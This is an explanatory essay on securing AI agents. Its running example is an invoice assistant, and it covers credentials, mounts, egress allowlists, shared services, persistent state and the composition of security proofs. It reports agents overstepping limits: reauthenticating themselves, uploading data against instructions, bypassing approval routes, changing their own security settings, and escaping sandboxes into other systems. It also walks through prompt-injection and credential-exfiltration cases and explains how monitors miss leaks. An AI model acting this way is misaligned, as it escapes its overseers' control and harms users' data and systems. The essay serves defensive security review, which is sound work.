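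Claude Cowork's virtual machine was supposed to have access to only two folders on the host. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the machine also had a writable connection to the rest of the host's files, which only root was meant to use. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that they could get an agent root access through a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel. The agent could then read and change files across the Mac, including stored credentials. The researchers estimated that about 500,000 users had been exposed. Anthropic closed the researchers' report without a direct fix, though later versions run Cowork in the cloud by default.

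The hypervisor worked as intended in this case, but the boundary failed because its most important restriction depended on the kernel inside the virtual machine. A reviewer can catch this kind of mistake on paper by crossing out every control that root could remove and checking whether the security claim still follows from the rest.

### Credentials

The remaining checks work best in this order: credentials, file mounts, egress, shared services and persistent state. Credentials come first because a secret kept out of the environment can't leak from it, whatever causes the agent to misbehave.

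In an internal exercise in February 2026, an employee at Anthropic ran a prompt in Claude Code that a researcher there had sent them. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs. The result measures how reliably this one prompt worked, and is little evidence of how often others would.

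The attack worked because Anthropic's model-level defences are meant to catch actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic points out that a human contractor would probably have followed it too. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach, or blocking the outgoing transfer, would have stopped the attack no matter who gave the instruction.

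Agents also acquire credentials when no attacker is involved. In an early test of Microsoft's agent, its GitHub access token expired. The agent read the orchestrator's source code, which was on the same machine, worked out how to log in again, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens to its own files. The agent had therefore set its own access, which the orchestrator was supposed to control.

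Microsoft's remedy lets tools use credentials without holding them. A tool that asks for a credential receives a meaningless handle instead. When the tool sends its request, a proxy outside the microVM checks the handle and substitutes a real, short-lived credential. Each handle works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. For example, an agent with a handle for sending code to one repository can't use it for another repository or to change the first repository's settings.

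A reviewer still has to check that the running system works this way. Microsoft's documentation says in one place that a service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process, and in another that tool code never handles tokens. Inspecting what a running tool can read would show whether it has access to a token.

For the invoice assistant, the payment service already holds the bank credential. A service should hold the mailbox password in the same way, because code that had the password could email anyone, bypassing the rule on replies. The credential for the supplier register should be read-only. With write access, code could add an attacker's account to the register and then request a payment that passes every check.

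### File mounts

A mount makes a folder from outside the environment available inside it. Anthropic offers three modes in Cowork: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The third limits the damage if an agent cleans up too much, although the agent may still be able to ruin a file by overwriting it.

Microsoft's login incident required only read access to the orchestrator's code, so the invoice assistant's environment shouldn't contain the orchestrator's source or settings, even as read-only files. Reviewers may overlook this because they tend to concentrate on what the agent can change.

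The agent needs to read invoice attachments, which come from strangers and require complicated software to open. The company can run the attachment reader in a separate sandbox that has no network access and contains only one attachment, mounted read-only, and an empty folder for the extracted text. A hostile file that takes over the reader can falsify the text of that invoice, but the payment rules already treat that text as untrusted. If the company destroys the sandbox after each file, the hostile file can't access the next supplier's invoice.

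### Egress and allowlists

Egress is network traffic leaving the environment. The usual control is an allowlist, which blocks every destination that isn't on it.

Such a list would have stopped another of the incidents at Microsoft. The agent needed to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the internet and uploaded the screenshot there. The upload went through because the network allowed it, even though the agent's instructions prohibited sending data out. The screenshot was only a test image, but it could have contained a customer's data.

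An allowlist is much weaker when an approved destination does many things. Willison reported a case that the security firm PromptArmor found in Claude Cowork, whose allowlist included Anthropic's own service because Cowork can't work without it. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy that controlled outgoing traffic let the files through because the address was approved. Anthropic wrote that the data was exfiltrated even though the sandbox had worked perfectly.

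Anthropic now treats each entry on the allowlist as a grant of every function that the agent can reach at that address. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but approving Anthropic's own address had also allowed uploads to any customer's account. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, draws the same distinction with the example of a gym's agent, whose permissions limited which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on.

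Anthropic's fix is a second proxy that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests carrying the session's token. This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers' software. A reviewer should therefore find out what happens to the check if the agent gains root access to the machine.

The proxy that approved the upload was custom-built and failed, while Anthropic's established isolation tools held. Anthropic's lesson, to be wary of custom components, is sound, but this case is weak evidence for it. The proxy applied its rule correctly, and a mature proxy with the same list of domains would also have let the files through. The mistake was that the rule didn't distinguish finely enough between requests. The Accomplish AI finding doesn't fit the lesson neatly either, because it combined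 a badly placed mount with a flaw in the Linux kernel, which is well-established software.

A reviewer also has to check the settings in force. The article by Microsoft's engineers describes egress that is closed by default, but Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* lists three network modes, and the default lets the agent reach any address on the internet. The strictest mode sends traffic through the customer's own network and firewalls, though administrators can exempt package managers, code repositories and other hosts. Connectors to outside services also bypass that network. According to Microsoft's network requirements, the strictest mode covers only calls from the sandbox, not those from the part that runs the agent's built-in tools.

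Written settings can also be wrong. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a misconfiguration had connected cybersecurity tests to the internet. In these incidents, Claude models that had been told they were offline broke into other organisations' systems. The quickest check is to try to reach a forbidden address from inside the environment, and to try again after every network change.

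The invoice assistant's orchestrator needs to reach four destinations: the model provider, the mail service, the supplier register and the payment service. The approved-domain case applies to the model provider, since an attacker can open an account there too. The company should add its own key to these requests outside the environment and reject any request that arrives with a different key. The mail service can send to anyone, so allowing the connection is safe only if the service itself enforces the rule on recipients. The payment service checks the account and amount of every request, so it needs no further network rule.

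### Shared services

Two environments that can't contact each other directly may still share a service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got out through a service shared by supposedly isolated test runs.

For each shared service, the reviewer should check whether one agent can leave something there that another will read, and whether the service can reach places that the agent can't. This applies to logging systems, file stores and the service that supplies software packages. Cowork's cloud version avoids some of the problem by giving each session its own sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, these sandboxes share no state and can't reach internal addresses, and connectors run on the server side, so their credentials never enter the sandbox.

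The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, argues that email, Slack and shared documents could carry hostile instructions between independently deployed agents, much as a shared service did between test runs. Anthropic encountered this risk after the credentials exercise, when its staff posted the working prompt in an internal Slack channel to discuss it and someone pointed out that other agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

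The accounts mailbox is a shared service in this sense. If the company later adds a purchasing agent that reads the same mailbox, that agent will also read the invoice assistant's replies. It should treat them as untrusted, like any other mail, because an attacker's invoice may have influenced their wording.

Services can also change after review. A company can inspect a tool installed on its own machines and pin the version, but the operator of a remote tool can alter it at any time. Microsoft found that a tool server could quietly extend what it offered after approval, and that the protocol could not detect this. If the supplier register is an outside service, its responses should pass a format check on arrival, and the reviewer should find out who can change the service.

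### Persistent state

Anything that remains after a run can affect the next one. A hostile instruction in the agent's memory, its settings or the files of a scheduled task is loaded again each time the agent starts.

Harmless-looking memories can also do damage. Microsoft's agent had instructions to shut down unused virtual machines only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent recalled a similar situation in which a shutdown had been safe and went ahead with this one through a route that the approval policy didn't cover. In another incident, it found a customer's password in a code repository, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. This left copies in the report and the agent's memory, where nobody would think to remove them when changing passwords.

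Microsoft currently lets the agent read freely, requires a person's approval for changes and blocks deletions. It is developing a guard outside the agent's reasoning loop that would score each action by its type, its target and the evidence for it, and let low-risk changes proceed. If that guard is a model, it becomes part of the trusted computing base for any claim about what the agent changes. Microsoft is also testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model receives them, but the filter can only remove secrets it recognises.

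Starting with a fresh environment each time removes most of these problems. According to Microsoft's documentation, each tool call runs in a new process that ends with the call, and the agent never stores raw query results permanently. It does keep summaries of what it learned, and it keeps conversations until someone deletes them. The password incident shows why a reviewer should read some of those summaries.

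The invoice assistant needs almost no memory. The company can build a new environment for each batch of mail and keep only the supplier register and the payment log, neither of which the agent can edit. The rule against paying an invoice twice depends on the log, and a routine rebuild would erase the log if it were stored inside the environment. The payment service should therefore write and store it.

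### Eleven attacks and the principles they broke

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* tests its principles against eleven published attacks on real products. Besides least privilege and complete mediation, the principles require that the trusted computing base resist tampering, that sensitive data flow only to places allowed to have it (secure information flow), and that the design allow for human mistakes. The paper finds a violation of secure information flow in all eleven cases. The table groups the attacks by the other principles involved.

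| Other principles violated | Attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Devin, exposed ports | Outsiders could read the agent's files |
| | Devin, secret leaks | Secrets left through the agent's ordinary tools |
| | Cursor | Secrets left after the agent read a hostile ticket |
| | Claude Code | Access keys left through a command that needed no approval |
| Least privilege, complete mediation | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private emails left through a link |
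| Least privilege, human mistakes | AI ClickFix | A web page led an agent to run hostile commands |
| Complete mediation | DeepSeek | An attacker took over a user's account |
| | Terminal DiLLMa | A tool's output triggered actions in the user's terminal |
| Tamper resistance | ChatGPT's memory | Planted instructions leaked later conversations |
| | Amp | The agent changed its own security settings |
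| Human mistakes | ChatGPT Operator | Personal data moved from one website to another |

The boundaries between the categories are loose. When discussing individual cases, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds least privilege for ChatGPT's memory, and complete mediation and tamper resistance for Cursor. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one researcher's blog, which is also listed among the paper's affiliations, so the counts don't show how common each failure is. The paper assigns the principles in hindsight. It argues that they could have prevented the attacks but doesn't repeat any attack against a corrected design.

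A reviewer who followed the five steps above but stopped at the sandbox would have missed the attacks on Copilot, DeepSeek and Terminal DiLLMa. In those attacks, the model's output took effect in the user's own browser or terminal, which no sandbox around the agent's code would cover. The invoice assistant's reports to the accountant are a similar path out of the sandbox, and the company can mostly close it by displaying the reports as plain text, without links or images.

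### Whether isolation can hold a capable model

All of these checks assume that well-built isolation holds. Critics argue that a sufficiently capable agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it, and they have some evidence. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who had expected the GPT-5.6-Cyber model to escape a virtual machine and found that "the frequency and manner of its success removed all doubt". The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much software to contain such an agent, and that even a display adds to the exposure.

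*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* answers that the environments in recent incidents didn't follow the principles. In OpenAI's case, the shared service left a gap in mediation, had more network access than it needed for its purpose, and let agents in separate runs write to the same place. Writing for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar similarly argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

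Anthropic's incidents are weak evidence for either side, because a model that finds an open connection hasn't broken through any isolation. OpenAI's case is harder for defenders of isolation, because OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand and the agents still got through using previously unknown flaws. An ordinary review might well have passed that environment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that containment is difficult to build when it depends on large, general-purpose services, and most agents today depend on several such services.

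The answer is also somewhat circular. A reference monitor has to be tamper-proof, so after any escape a defender of the principles can say that the monitor wasn't tamper-proof and the environment therefore never met them. To avoid this, someone would have to specify a conforming environment in advance, including its permitted services, exposed interfaces and software versions. Testers would then give capable models, with their safeguards off, plenty of time to try to get out, and record how each escape happened.

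Better engineering would be the answer if the escapes used routes that the written requirements already prohibited, but the critics would be right if models kept finding new flaws in small components that met every requirement. Another useful test would be to remove software from the environment step by step, starting with features like the display, and check whether escapes become rare or level off, and whether the next model reverses the gain. OpenAI says it is investing in having its own models continuously test its isolation. Those tests could supply much of this evidence if OpenAI published the causes of the failures as well as the fixes.

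On present evidence, the critics are more convincing about agents that get a general-purpose computer with a shell, a browser and shared services. The invoice assistant is easier to secure because none of its four tools needs to run code written by the model. Its orchestrator can accept four kinds of structured request and reject everything else, which leaves even a very capable model little software to attack. The company would lose that advantage if it added a code interpreter to handle the occasional difficult spreadsheet.

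## Combining reviewed parts into a claim about the whole agent

The reviewer has examined the invoice assistant's orchestrator, rules and execution environment separately. Each review made assumptions about the other parts, so the whole agent can still fail even though every part passed. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that defences built for a single point rarely compose, and list compositional security as an open problem.

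### What each part assumes

The usual method is assume-guarantee reasoning. For each part *i*, the reviewer writes down an assumption *Aᵢ* and a guarantee *Gᵢ*. Reviewing the part establishes only that

if *Aᵢ* holds, then *Gᵢ* holds.

The guarantee becomes usable once another part, or something in the surroundings such as an office procedure, makes the assumption true. This is called discharging the assumption. For the invoice assistant, the list might look like this:

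| Part | Guarantees | Assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Money goes only to registered accounts, and no payment exceeds the open order | The register is accurate and current; nothing else holds the bank credential |
| Supplier register | Entries are what two employees confirmed | The employees checked with the real supplier |
| Mail service | A reply goes only to a supplier who may read everything in it | The labels on the text are right |
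| Orchestrator | Text carries the labels of everything that went into it | Each tool labels its results correctly |
| Execution environment | Code inside reaches the bank, register and mail only through these services | The hypervisor and network settings work |

Most of these assumptions are the responsibility of a particular component or person. The environment lets only the payment service access the bank credential, and the orchestrator supplies the labels that the mail service needs. The phone call to the supplier happens outside the software, but the reviewer can ask who makes it and decide whether to rely on it.

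Nobody updates the register after a payment. Suppose the paper merchant has an open order for €5,000 and the agent pays an invoice for €4,200. The open order should fall to €800, but the register still shows €5,000 because the agent can only read it and the payment service writes only to its own log. A second invoice for €4,200 under a new number then passes both the amount rule and the duplicate rule, so the company pays €8,400 on a €5,000 order. No part malfunctioned, and the claim about registered accounts is still true, but a claim that the company never pays more than it ordered would be false.

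The payment service can guarantee the assumption itself by subtracting the payments in its own log from the order's total. It has to check the remaining amount and log the payment in one uninterrupted step, or two simultaneous requests will both be checked against the full €5,000.

To find such gaps, a reviewer can add a column to the table that names the part that satisfies each assumption and where in the code it does so, and then report any empty cell as a finding.

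### Circular assumptions

The column can be completely filled in even though nothing gets checked. Suppose the orchestrator's reviewer notes that wrong amounts are harmless because the payment service checks them, while the payment service's reviewer notes that the orchestrator has already checked every amount it sends. Each assumption now has an owner, but each review shows only that the amount is right if the other part checks it, which is true even if neither part checks anything.

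Checks made by people can be circular in the same way. Suppose an employee confirms a new bank account by phoning the number in the register, but a colleague copied that number last month from the signature of an email. The call is reliable only if the email was genuine, which is what the call was supposed to establish.

A circular argument, in which each part's guarantee depends on the other's, can be sound if each depends only on the other's earlier steps. Suppose each of two parts keeps its guarantee at step *n* + 1 as long as the other has kept its own up to step *n*. If both start in a safe state, neither can be the first to fail, so neither ever fails. This argument works only for violations that happen at a definite step of a single run, such as a payment to the wrong account. A leak has no such step, because it shows only when runs are compared. In *A General Theory of Composition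 for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) points out that a well-known composition principle by Abadi and Lamport covers properties of single runs, so it can't be applied directly to many confidentiality properties.

### Rushby's separation kernel

Operating-system designers ran into the problem of combining proofs in the 1970s. Their security kernels enforced one rule across a whole system, such as that information never flows from a higher classification to a lower one. But some ordinary programs had to break the rule. For example, a program that manages a printer has to read files of every classification and then delete them, and when a highly classified program deletes a lower-classified file, that counts as a downward flow. Designers therefore exempted such programs as "trusted processes". Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, objected that nobody knew how to combine what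 they had proved about the kernel with what they had proved about the exempted programs, so there was no real justification for claiming to verify these systems.

Rushby proposed designing a secure system as if each component had its own machine, with a few wires between the machines. Individual components enforce the security policy, each according to its job. The kernel, which Rushby called a separation kernel, does not depend on the policy. It only makes one shared computer behave, for each component, exactly like a separate machine with those wires. Engineers can then verify the kernel and the components independently.

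Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts a computer's traffic before it reaches a network. A "red" component handles the readable data, a "black" component handles the network, and an encryption unit sits between them. Red and black also have to exchange packet headers in readable form, so the design includes a bypass around the encryption unit. The software in red is too large to verify, and it might send user data through the bypass. Rushby puts a small censor on the bypass that lets through only traffic formatted like legitimate headers. Apart from the encryption unit, which is a trusted physical device, the censor is the only component with a security-critical task.

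Rushby proves that the kernel provides no other channels by removing the known ones. Two components communicate through a shared object *X*, which one writes and the other reads. The proof replaces *X* with two separate objects, *X₁* for the first component and *X₂* for the second. If the components are then completely isolated, *X* was the only channel between them. One working separation kernel used only about 5,000 words of memory. It ran a fixed set of programs, left scheduling to them, and banned devices from accessing memory directly.

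In the invoice assistant, the execution environment acts as the separation kernel and the payment service acts as the censor. A reviewer can imitate the proof by disconnecting the mail, register, payment and model services and then running hostile code inside the environment. If the code still affects anything outside, there is an unlisted channel. If it doesn't, the test proves much less than Rushby's argument, which covers every state of the kernel. Neither method limits what a permitted connection can carry. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a shared service that they had permission to use.

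### Secure parts that leak when connected

McCullough (1988) showed in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* that connecting two systems that satisfy noninterference (no secret affects what an outsider sees) can produce one that does not. A small example with two agents, A and B, shows how.

1. Each agent sends and receives confidential messages. When it has finished, it publishes one word, "odd" or "even", for the total number it has sent and received.
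2. Each agent tosses a coin to decide whether to send an odd or an even number of messages. Its word is therefore equally likely to be "odd" or "even" whatever it received, so the word alone reveals nothing.
3. An engineer now connects the agents, so that A's messages go to B and B's go to A. A also receives *x* messages from a confidential outside source.
4. If A sends *a* messages and B sends *b*, A's total is *x* + *a* + *b* and B's is *a* + *b*.

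The coin tosses that protected each agent alone appear in both totals and cancel out, so the totals differ by *x*. The two published words therefore differ exactly when *x* is odd, and anyone who reads both learns something about the confidential source.

The leak depends on the feedback loop between A and B. If B's messages went somewhere else, B's total would be *a* + *b* and A's would be *x* + *a*, and the two words together would reveal nothing about *x*. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that, in general, composition without feedback preserves noninterference. They also gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it when there is feedback.

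Agents normally contain feedback loops, because the model's output goes to a tool and the tool's result comes back to the model. Two agents that read the same mailbox also form a loop. A reviewer therefore can't rely on the simpler theorem for most agent systems, but can look for stronger properties in the parts. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one such property, restrictiveness, which limits what a user can infer about sensitive information. Any collection of restrictive systems connected together is also restrictive.

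McLean examined whether several such properties still hold when systems are connected in different ways. Most hold when one system feeds the next in a chain, but only two hold in general when there is feedback. One of these is separability, under which any confidential behaviour can occur alongside any public behaviour. It is simpler than restrictiveness, but it also stops public information from influencing confidential work. An assistant that files public price lists next to secret ones has to allow that influence.

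Many tools that check ordinary programs, including Jif and SPARK Examiner, enforce a version of noninterference that lets a secret influence whether a program makes progress. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two programs that each meet this condition can be insecure when they run side by side. The theorem about the LLMbda calculus makes a similar allowance, so it would be unwise to assume, without a further argument, that two agents are secure together because each has that proof.

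### Replacing a part with a more specific one

A leak can appear even when the connections stay the same. Suppose merchant B's secret price is either high or low, and the assistant answers merchant A's offer by accepting it or asking for a discount. A reviewer describes the model as a part that may do either in any situation. There are four possible runs:

Σ = {(high, accept), (high, ask), (low, accept), (low, ask)}.

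Merchant A sees only the second item in each pair. Both answers are possible with both prices, so neither answer rules out a price, and this description of the system is secure in the sense that McLean studies. Now the company installs a model that always behaves in the same way:

Σ′ = {(high, accept), (low, ask)}.

Every run in Σ′ is also in Σ, so the new model never does anything the description excluded. Engineers call Σ′ a refinement of Σ and normally treat it as a correct implementation. But merchant A can now tell the price from the answer. McLean uses a similar pair of systems to show that correct implementations of a secure specification may be insecure. In that pair, the refined system repeats confidential input as public output.

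Rules about single runs don't have this problem. If every run in Σ pays only registered accounts, then so does every run in any part of Σ. The company can therefore replace the model without reviewing the claim about registered accounts again, as advocates of separation promise. But it can't keep a claim about leaks if the argument for it was that the old model might have answered either way.

A reviewer can interpret "the model may do anything" in two ways. The first is to check that the set of all possible answers reveals nothing, but a particular model can still leak when this check passes. The second is to show that no leak occurs with any individual model, including the worst. The theorem about LLMbda is of the second kind, because it holds for any fixed distribution from which the model draws its responses. A simple design can achieve the same thing by never showing merchant B's price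 to the model that writes to merchant A.

The first reading is weak even if nobody changes the model, because it ignores probability. Suppose a model asks for a discount 99% of the time when the price is low and 1% of the time when it is high. The model could ask or not ask at either price, but merchant A can almost always guess correctly whether the price is low or high.

### Two permitted calls

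A short sequence of tool calls can pass every check and still leak a price outright:

```
look_up_supplier("merchant B")
    returns: agreed price, €38 a box
send_reply("merchant A",
    "Another supplier charges €38 a box. Can you match it?")
```

The assistant is allowed to read the register and to write to a registered supplier, so a guard that checks each call separately would allow both. The company's rule on replies stops the second call, but only if every part between the two calls preserves merchant B's label on the price.

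The leak is harder to stop if the reply contains no price. The assistant might look up the €38 and then write only "Can you do better?", which it would not have written if merchant B were more expensive. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) study this kind of leak in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, using a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot is a confidential job interview and it offers slot 11. Each offer is fine on its own, but which one the assistant makes depends on the secret.

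They define the rule in terms of pairs of runs. Let *D* extract the part of the context that the task may use, here the free and busy times. Let *α* extract the part of the output that matters to the policy, here the slots offered. For any two runs *t* and *t*′ with the same task,

if *D*(context of *t*) = *D*(context of *t*′), then *α*(output of *t*) = *α*(output of *t*′).

The paper's main theorem covers monitors that see only one run at a time and never raise false alarms. They can't detect any of these leaks, whichever model or method they use. The rule compares runs, and a run always agrees with itself, so no single run breaks the rule and any flag would be a false alarm. The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definition. A monitor can still detect leaks if it accepts false alarms, as label-tracking designs such as LLMbda do, or if it compares runs while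 the agent is working. An auditor can also replay the agent with different secrets.

Pandey and colleagues then had nine language models from eight developers act as guards on ten versions of the scheduling case, testing each version three times. When the models judged one action at a time, eight blocked none of the 30 leaking runs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked 3 of 30, but it also blocked 1 of 30 harmless runs. All nine consistently blocked an obvious attack, in which an injected instruction told the agent to forward data. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 cases and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

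The single-action result is expected from the theorem. The paired result is less informative than it looks because the researchers don't report how often the same models flagged harmless pairs. Two runs of an agent can differ by chance or because the agent breaks ties in a harmless way. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that no finite number of runs can settle the question with certainty when an agent behaves randomly.

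Other harmful sequences are easier to catch. In a second experiment, an agent using Qwen3-30B was allowed to share calendar details up to a total the user had agreed to. Each disclosure was permissible on its own, but in 22 of 60 runs the total exceeded the limit. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, the total still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total reduced this to zero and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. An agent using Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

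Pandey and colleagues also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked the reason for a busy slot. They found no leaks in 80 trials, which puts the true rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. This result came from the model's own behaviour, and they warn that it may not hold for the next model. Because of the refinement problem, someone has to repeat the paired test after each change of model.

The invoice company can avoid much of that work by starting a new conversation for each supplier and giving the assistant only that supplier's register entry and mail. The assistant then can't use one supplier's price to bargain with another, which would be a drawback for some companies.

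### CONTINUITY

An assumption can also fail because a part between the check and the action changes what was checked. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice assistant. A policy gateway approves a payment of 5,000 to "merchant 9". An adapter, which translates requests into the bank's format, has to replace that name with an account number. A compromised adapter inserts the attacker's account number and signs the result. The signature is valid, the payment tool is on the approved list, and a permit issued after this step matches the attacker's payment, but nothing connects the account number to the name that the gateway approved.

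Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, write a contract for each part. It states what the part assumes, what it guarantees, which fields it must leave alone, and which it may change under what relation. The adapter may replace a name with an account number only if a separate, trusted directory has signed that particular pairing. They prove that every protected action will have a complete chain of evidence behind it, whatever the model proposes, if seven conditions hold and nobody can break the cryptography:

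1. The chain starts from a grant that a trusted authority has signed.
2. The starting grant or an earlier part establishes whatever each part assumes.
3. Every security-relevant field arrives unchanged or with checked evidence for the change.
4. Authority never grows along the way without a new grant, and an untrusted value can fill a protected field only with a signed release for that exact value.
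5. The permit and the service that acts on it refer to the same exact action.
6. That service checks immediately before acting that the permit is current and unused.
7. Every route to the effect runs through such a service.

The first two conditions exclude circular arguments. Without the first, a compromised part could start a chain by declaring itself authorised for everything. The check in the fourth condition would then pass, because authority would never grow along the chain.

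To test their prototype, Zheng and Yang defined 32 classes of fault, such as an expired release, a replayed permit, and untrusted text that passes through memory and loses its label. They created each fault in four settings, including payments and email, with 20 variations, for 2,560 attacks in all. They also ran less complete combinations of controls:

| Controls | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|
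| List of approved tools | 100% |
| Policy gateway | 96.9% |
| Gateway that also checks where values came from | 84.4% |
| Permit for the exact final action | 81.3% |
| Policy gateway and provenance checks with an exact permit | 65.6% |
| CONTINUITY | 0% |

CONTINUITY also completed all 700 harmless tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones to a person. The whole process took about 7 milliseconds per action, not counting time spent on the model and the network.

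These percentages are weak evidence about real attacks. The same people built the checks and designed the faults, and the 20 variations change only details such as names and amounts, so the suite contains 128 distinct tests. The tests ran without a model, and the incomplete combinations are simplified controls that Zheng and Yang wrote themselves. The results do support the claims that the code enforces its own specification and that controls that each look adequate can leave many gaps when combined. Zheng and Yang also removed checks one at a time to see which gaps each had closed. Without provenance for individual fields, 24 of the 128 tests caused harm again, and 24 did when one route bypassed the final service. Removing the check that authority never grows reopened no gaps, because other checks caught the same faults.

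The design also adds parts to the trusted computing base. The verifying code is about 1,500 lines, but the claim depends on everyone who may sign a grant, a release or a directory entry. If the directory pairs the merchant with the wrong account, CONTINUITY will produce valid evidence for a payment to that account. The surrounding software must record everything the model was shown, but the prototype does not check this.

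The invoice company doesn't need most of this, because its payment service looks up the registered account itself and sends the payment to the bank, with no adapter between the check and the payment. Contracts like these become worth the effort when several teams or companies supply the parts between a check and its effect.

### AGATE

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate to existing agent harnesses to track what happened in earlier steps. In its opening example, an agent reads a "deployment check" value from a file and writes it into a public internet address record, as its instructions require. Each step looks harmless, but the value is really the server's credential, and the attacker can read the record.

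The gate checks whether the operator or a genuine approval permits each action, and whether the data in the action may go where it is being sent. It makes these decisions without a model. An approval covers one exact set of parameters and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. Text in a document claiming that the user approved something has no effect. To track data, the gate stores fingerprints of overlapping 12-character stretches of what the agent reads and looks for them in outgoing requests.

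Text matching is easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL's labels, which need an interpreter that tracks every value, but it is also easier to evade. In one test, the agent's memory contained a forged note granting standing permission to delete mail. The gate denied a request because its content matched an untrusted source. The agent then rewrote the parameters, and a later call reached the simulated deletion tool. A competitor's price could evade the check in the same way if the model spelled it out in words.

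The gate also obstructs legitimate work, because copying text from one file to another looks the same whether or not an attacker asked for it. It issued eight denials across six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Zhang and colleagues traced five of the denials to legitimate reuse of content and two to mistaken matches on file names. They did not measure how many tasks failed as a result.

Their collection of 153 attack chains records attacks they ran, many without the gate, and includes cases where the model refused, so it does not measure detection either. Without the gate, agents carried out 12 of 46 attacks whose text showed a malicious purpose and 23 of 52 that used routine wording and hid the attack in the structure of the task. The two groups contained different tasks, so wording may not explain the difference. But the result fits the worry that a model that recognises an openly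 hostile request may miss the same harm when the steps look ordinary.

The property a reviewer would most like a gate to have is what Zhang and colleagues call decomposition invariance. A gate has it if the same harmful effect gets the same verdict however an attacker divides it into steps. They treat it as a research goal and say that their experiments don't establish it. A proper test would hold the policy and the effect fixed while varying the number of steps, the tools and the sessions.

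### Layers that fail together

Since no single check catches everything, companies often stack several. Suppose the invoice assistant has an email filter, a model trained to resist injections, and a classifier that reviews each reply, and that each misses 1 attack in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss the same attack with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that one attack in a thousand exploits a weakness that all three share. Let *c* = 0.001 be the probability of such an attack and *q* each layer's miss rate on the others. Each layer still misses 1 in 100 overall if *q* is about 0.009. The probability that an attack gets past all three is

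*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*³ ≈ 0.001 + 0.0000007,

or about one in a thousand. Among 10,000 hostile emails, the company should expect ten successes instead of a 1% chance of one. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly change the result, because almost all the remaining risk is in *c*.

The agent, the filter and the classifier are likely to share weaknesses if they all use the same underlying model, but using models from different vendors may not help. In Pandey and colleagues' experiment, almost all of the nine judges, which came from eight developers, approved the same leak because each saw only one action at a time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes another cause of shared weaknesses. If many agents load the same popular add-on or shared memory record, and it contains a dormant instruction, one trigger can activate that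 instruction in all of them at once.

Testers can't calculate *c* from the layers' separate miss rates. They have to run every attack through all three layers, even when the first has already blocked it, and count how often all three fail. If they see no joint failure in 3,000 randomly chosen attacks, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in a thousand. To support a claim of one in a million, they would need about three million attacks with no joint failure. An attacker who finds a shared weakness will use it again, so the joint failure rate in next month's mail may be far higher than in the test.

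Ordinary code helps here because it fails for different reasons than a classifier does. An email that a classifier wrongly accepts has no effect on a comparison of two account numbers. But the account check shares a weakness with other safeguards that rely on the same register. If a clerk has entered a fraudster's account in the register, the check will pass, and an accountant who confirms payments against the register will approve the payment too.

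### Dependencies that run one way

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a protocol for agents from different companies that is meant to stay secure when its layers combine. The bottom layer gives each agent a signed identity card that lists the most it may ever do. The layers above it handle finding other agents, agreeing on permissions and keeping records. Each layer relies only on those below it. When two agents start a session, the permitted actions are

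*S*(session) = *S*(policy) ∩ *S*(agent A) ∩ *S*(agent B),

where the last two sets come from the identity cards. A mistake in the policy can therefore remove permissions or fail to remove them, but can't grant anything beyond the cards.

No layer relies on one above it, so the formula rules out one kind of mistake, circular dependence between layers. But the design also requires trust in the components at the bottom. Zou and colleagues assume that a global registry issues the cards honestly and keeps its main key safe, and that a protected kernel on each agent's machine guards the agent's own key and never signs without authorisation. Anyone who steals the registry's key can issue cards with any permissions, and every layer above will accept them. The registry is therefore a common cause of failure for all four layers. Zou and colleagues leave the detailed proofs to later publications, so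 a reviewer can't yet check the claim that the layers compose.

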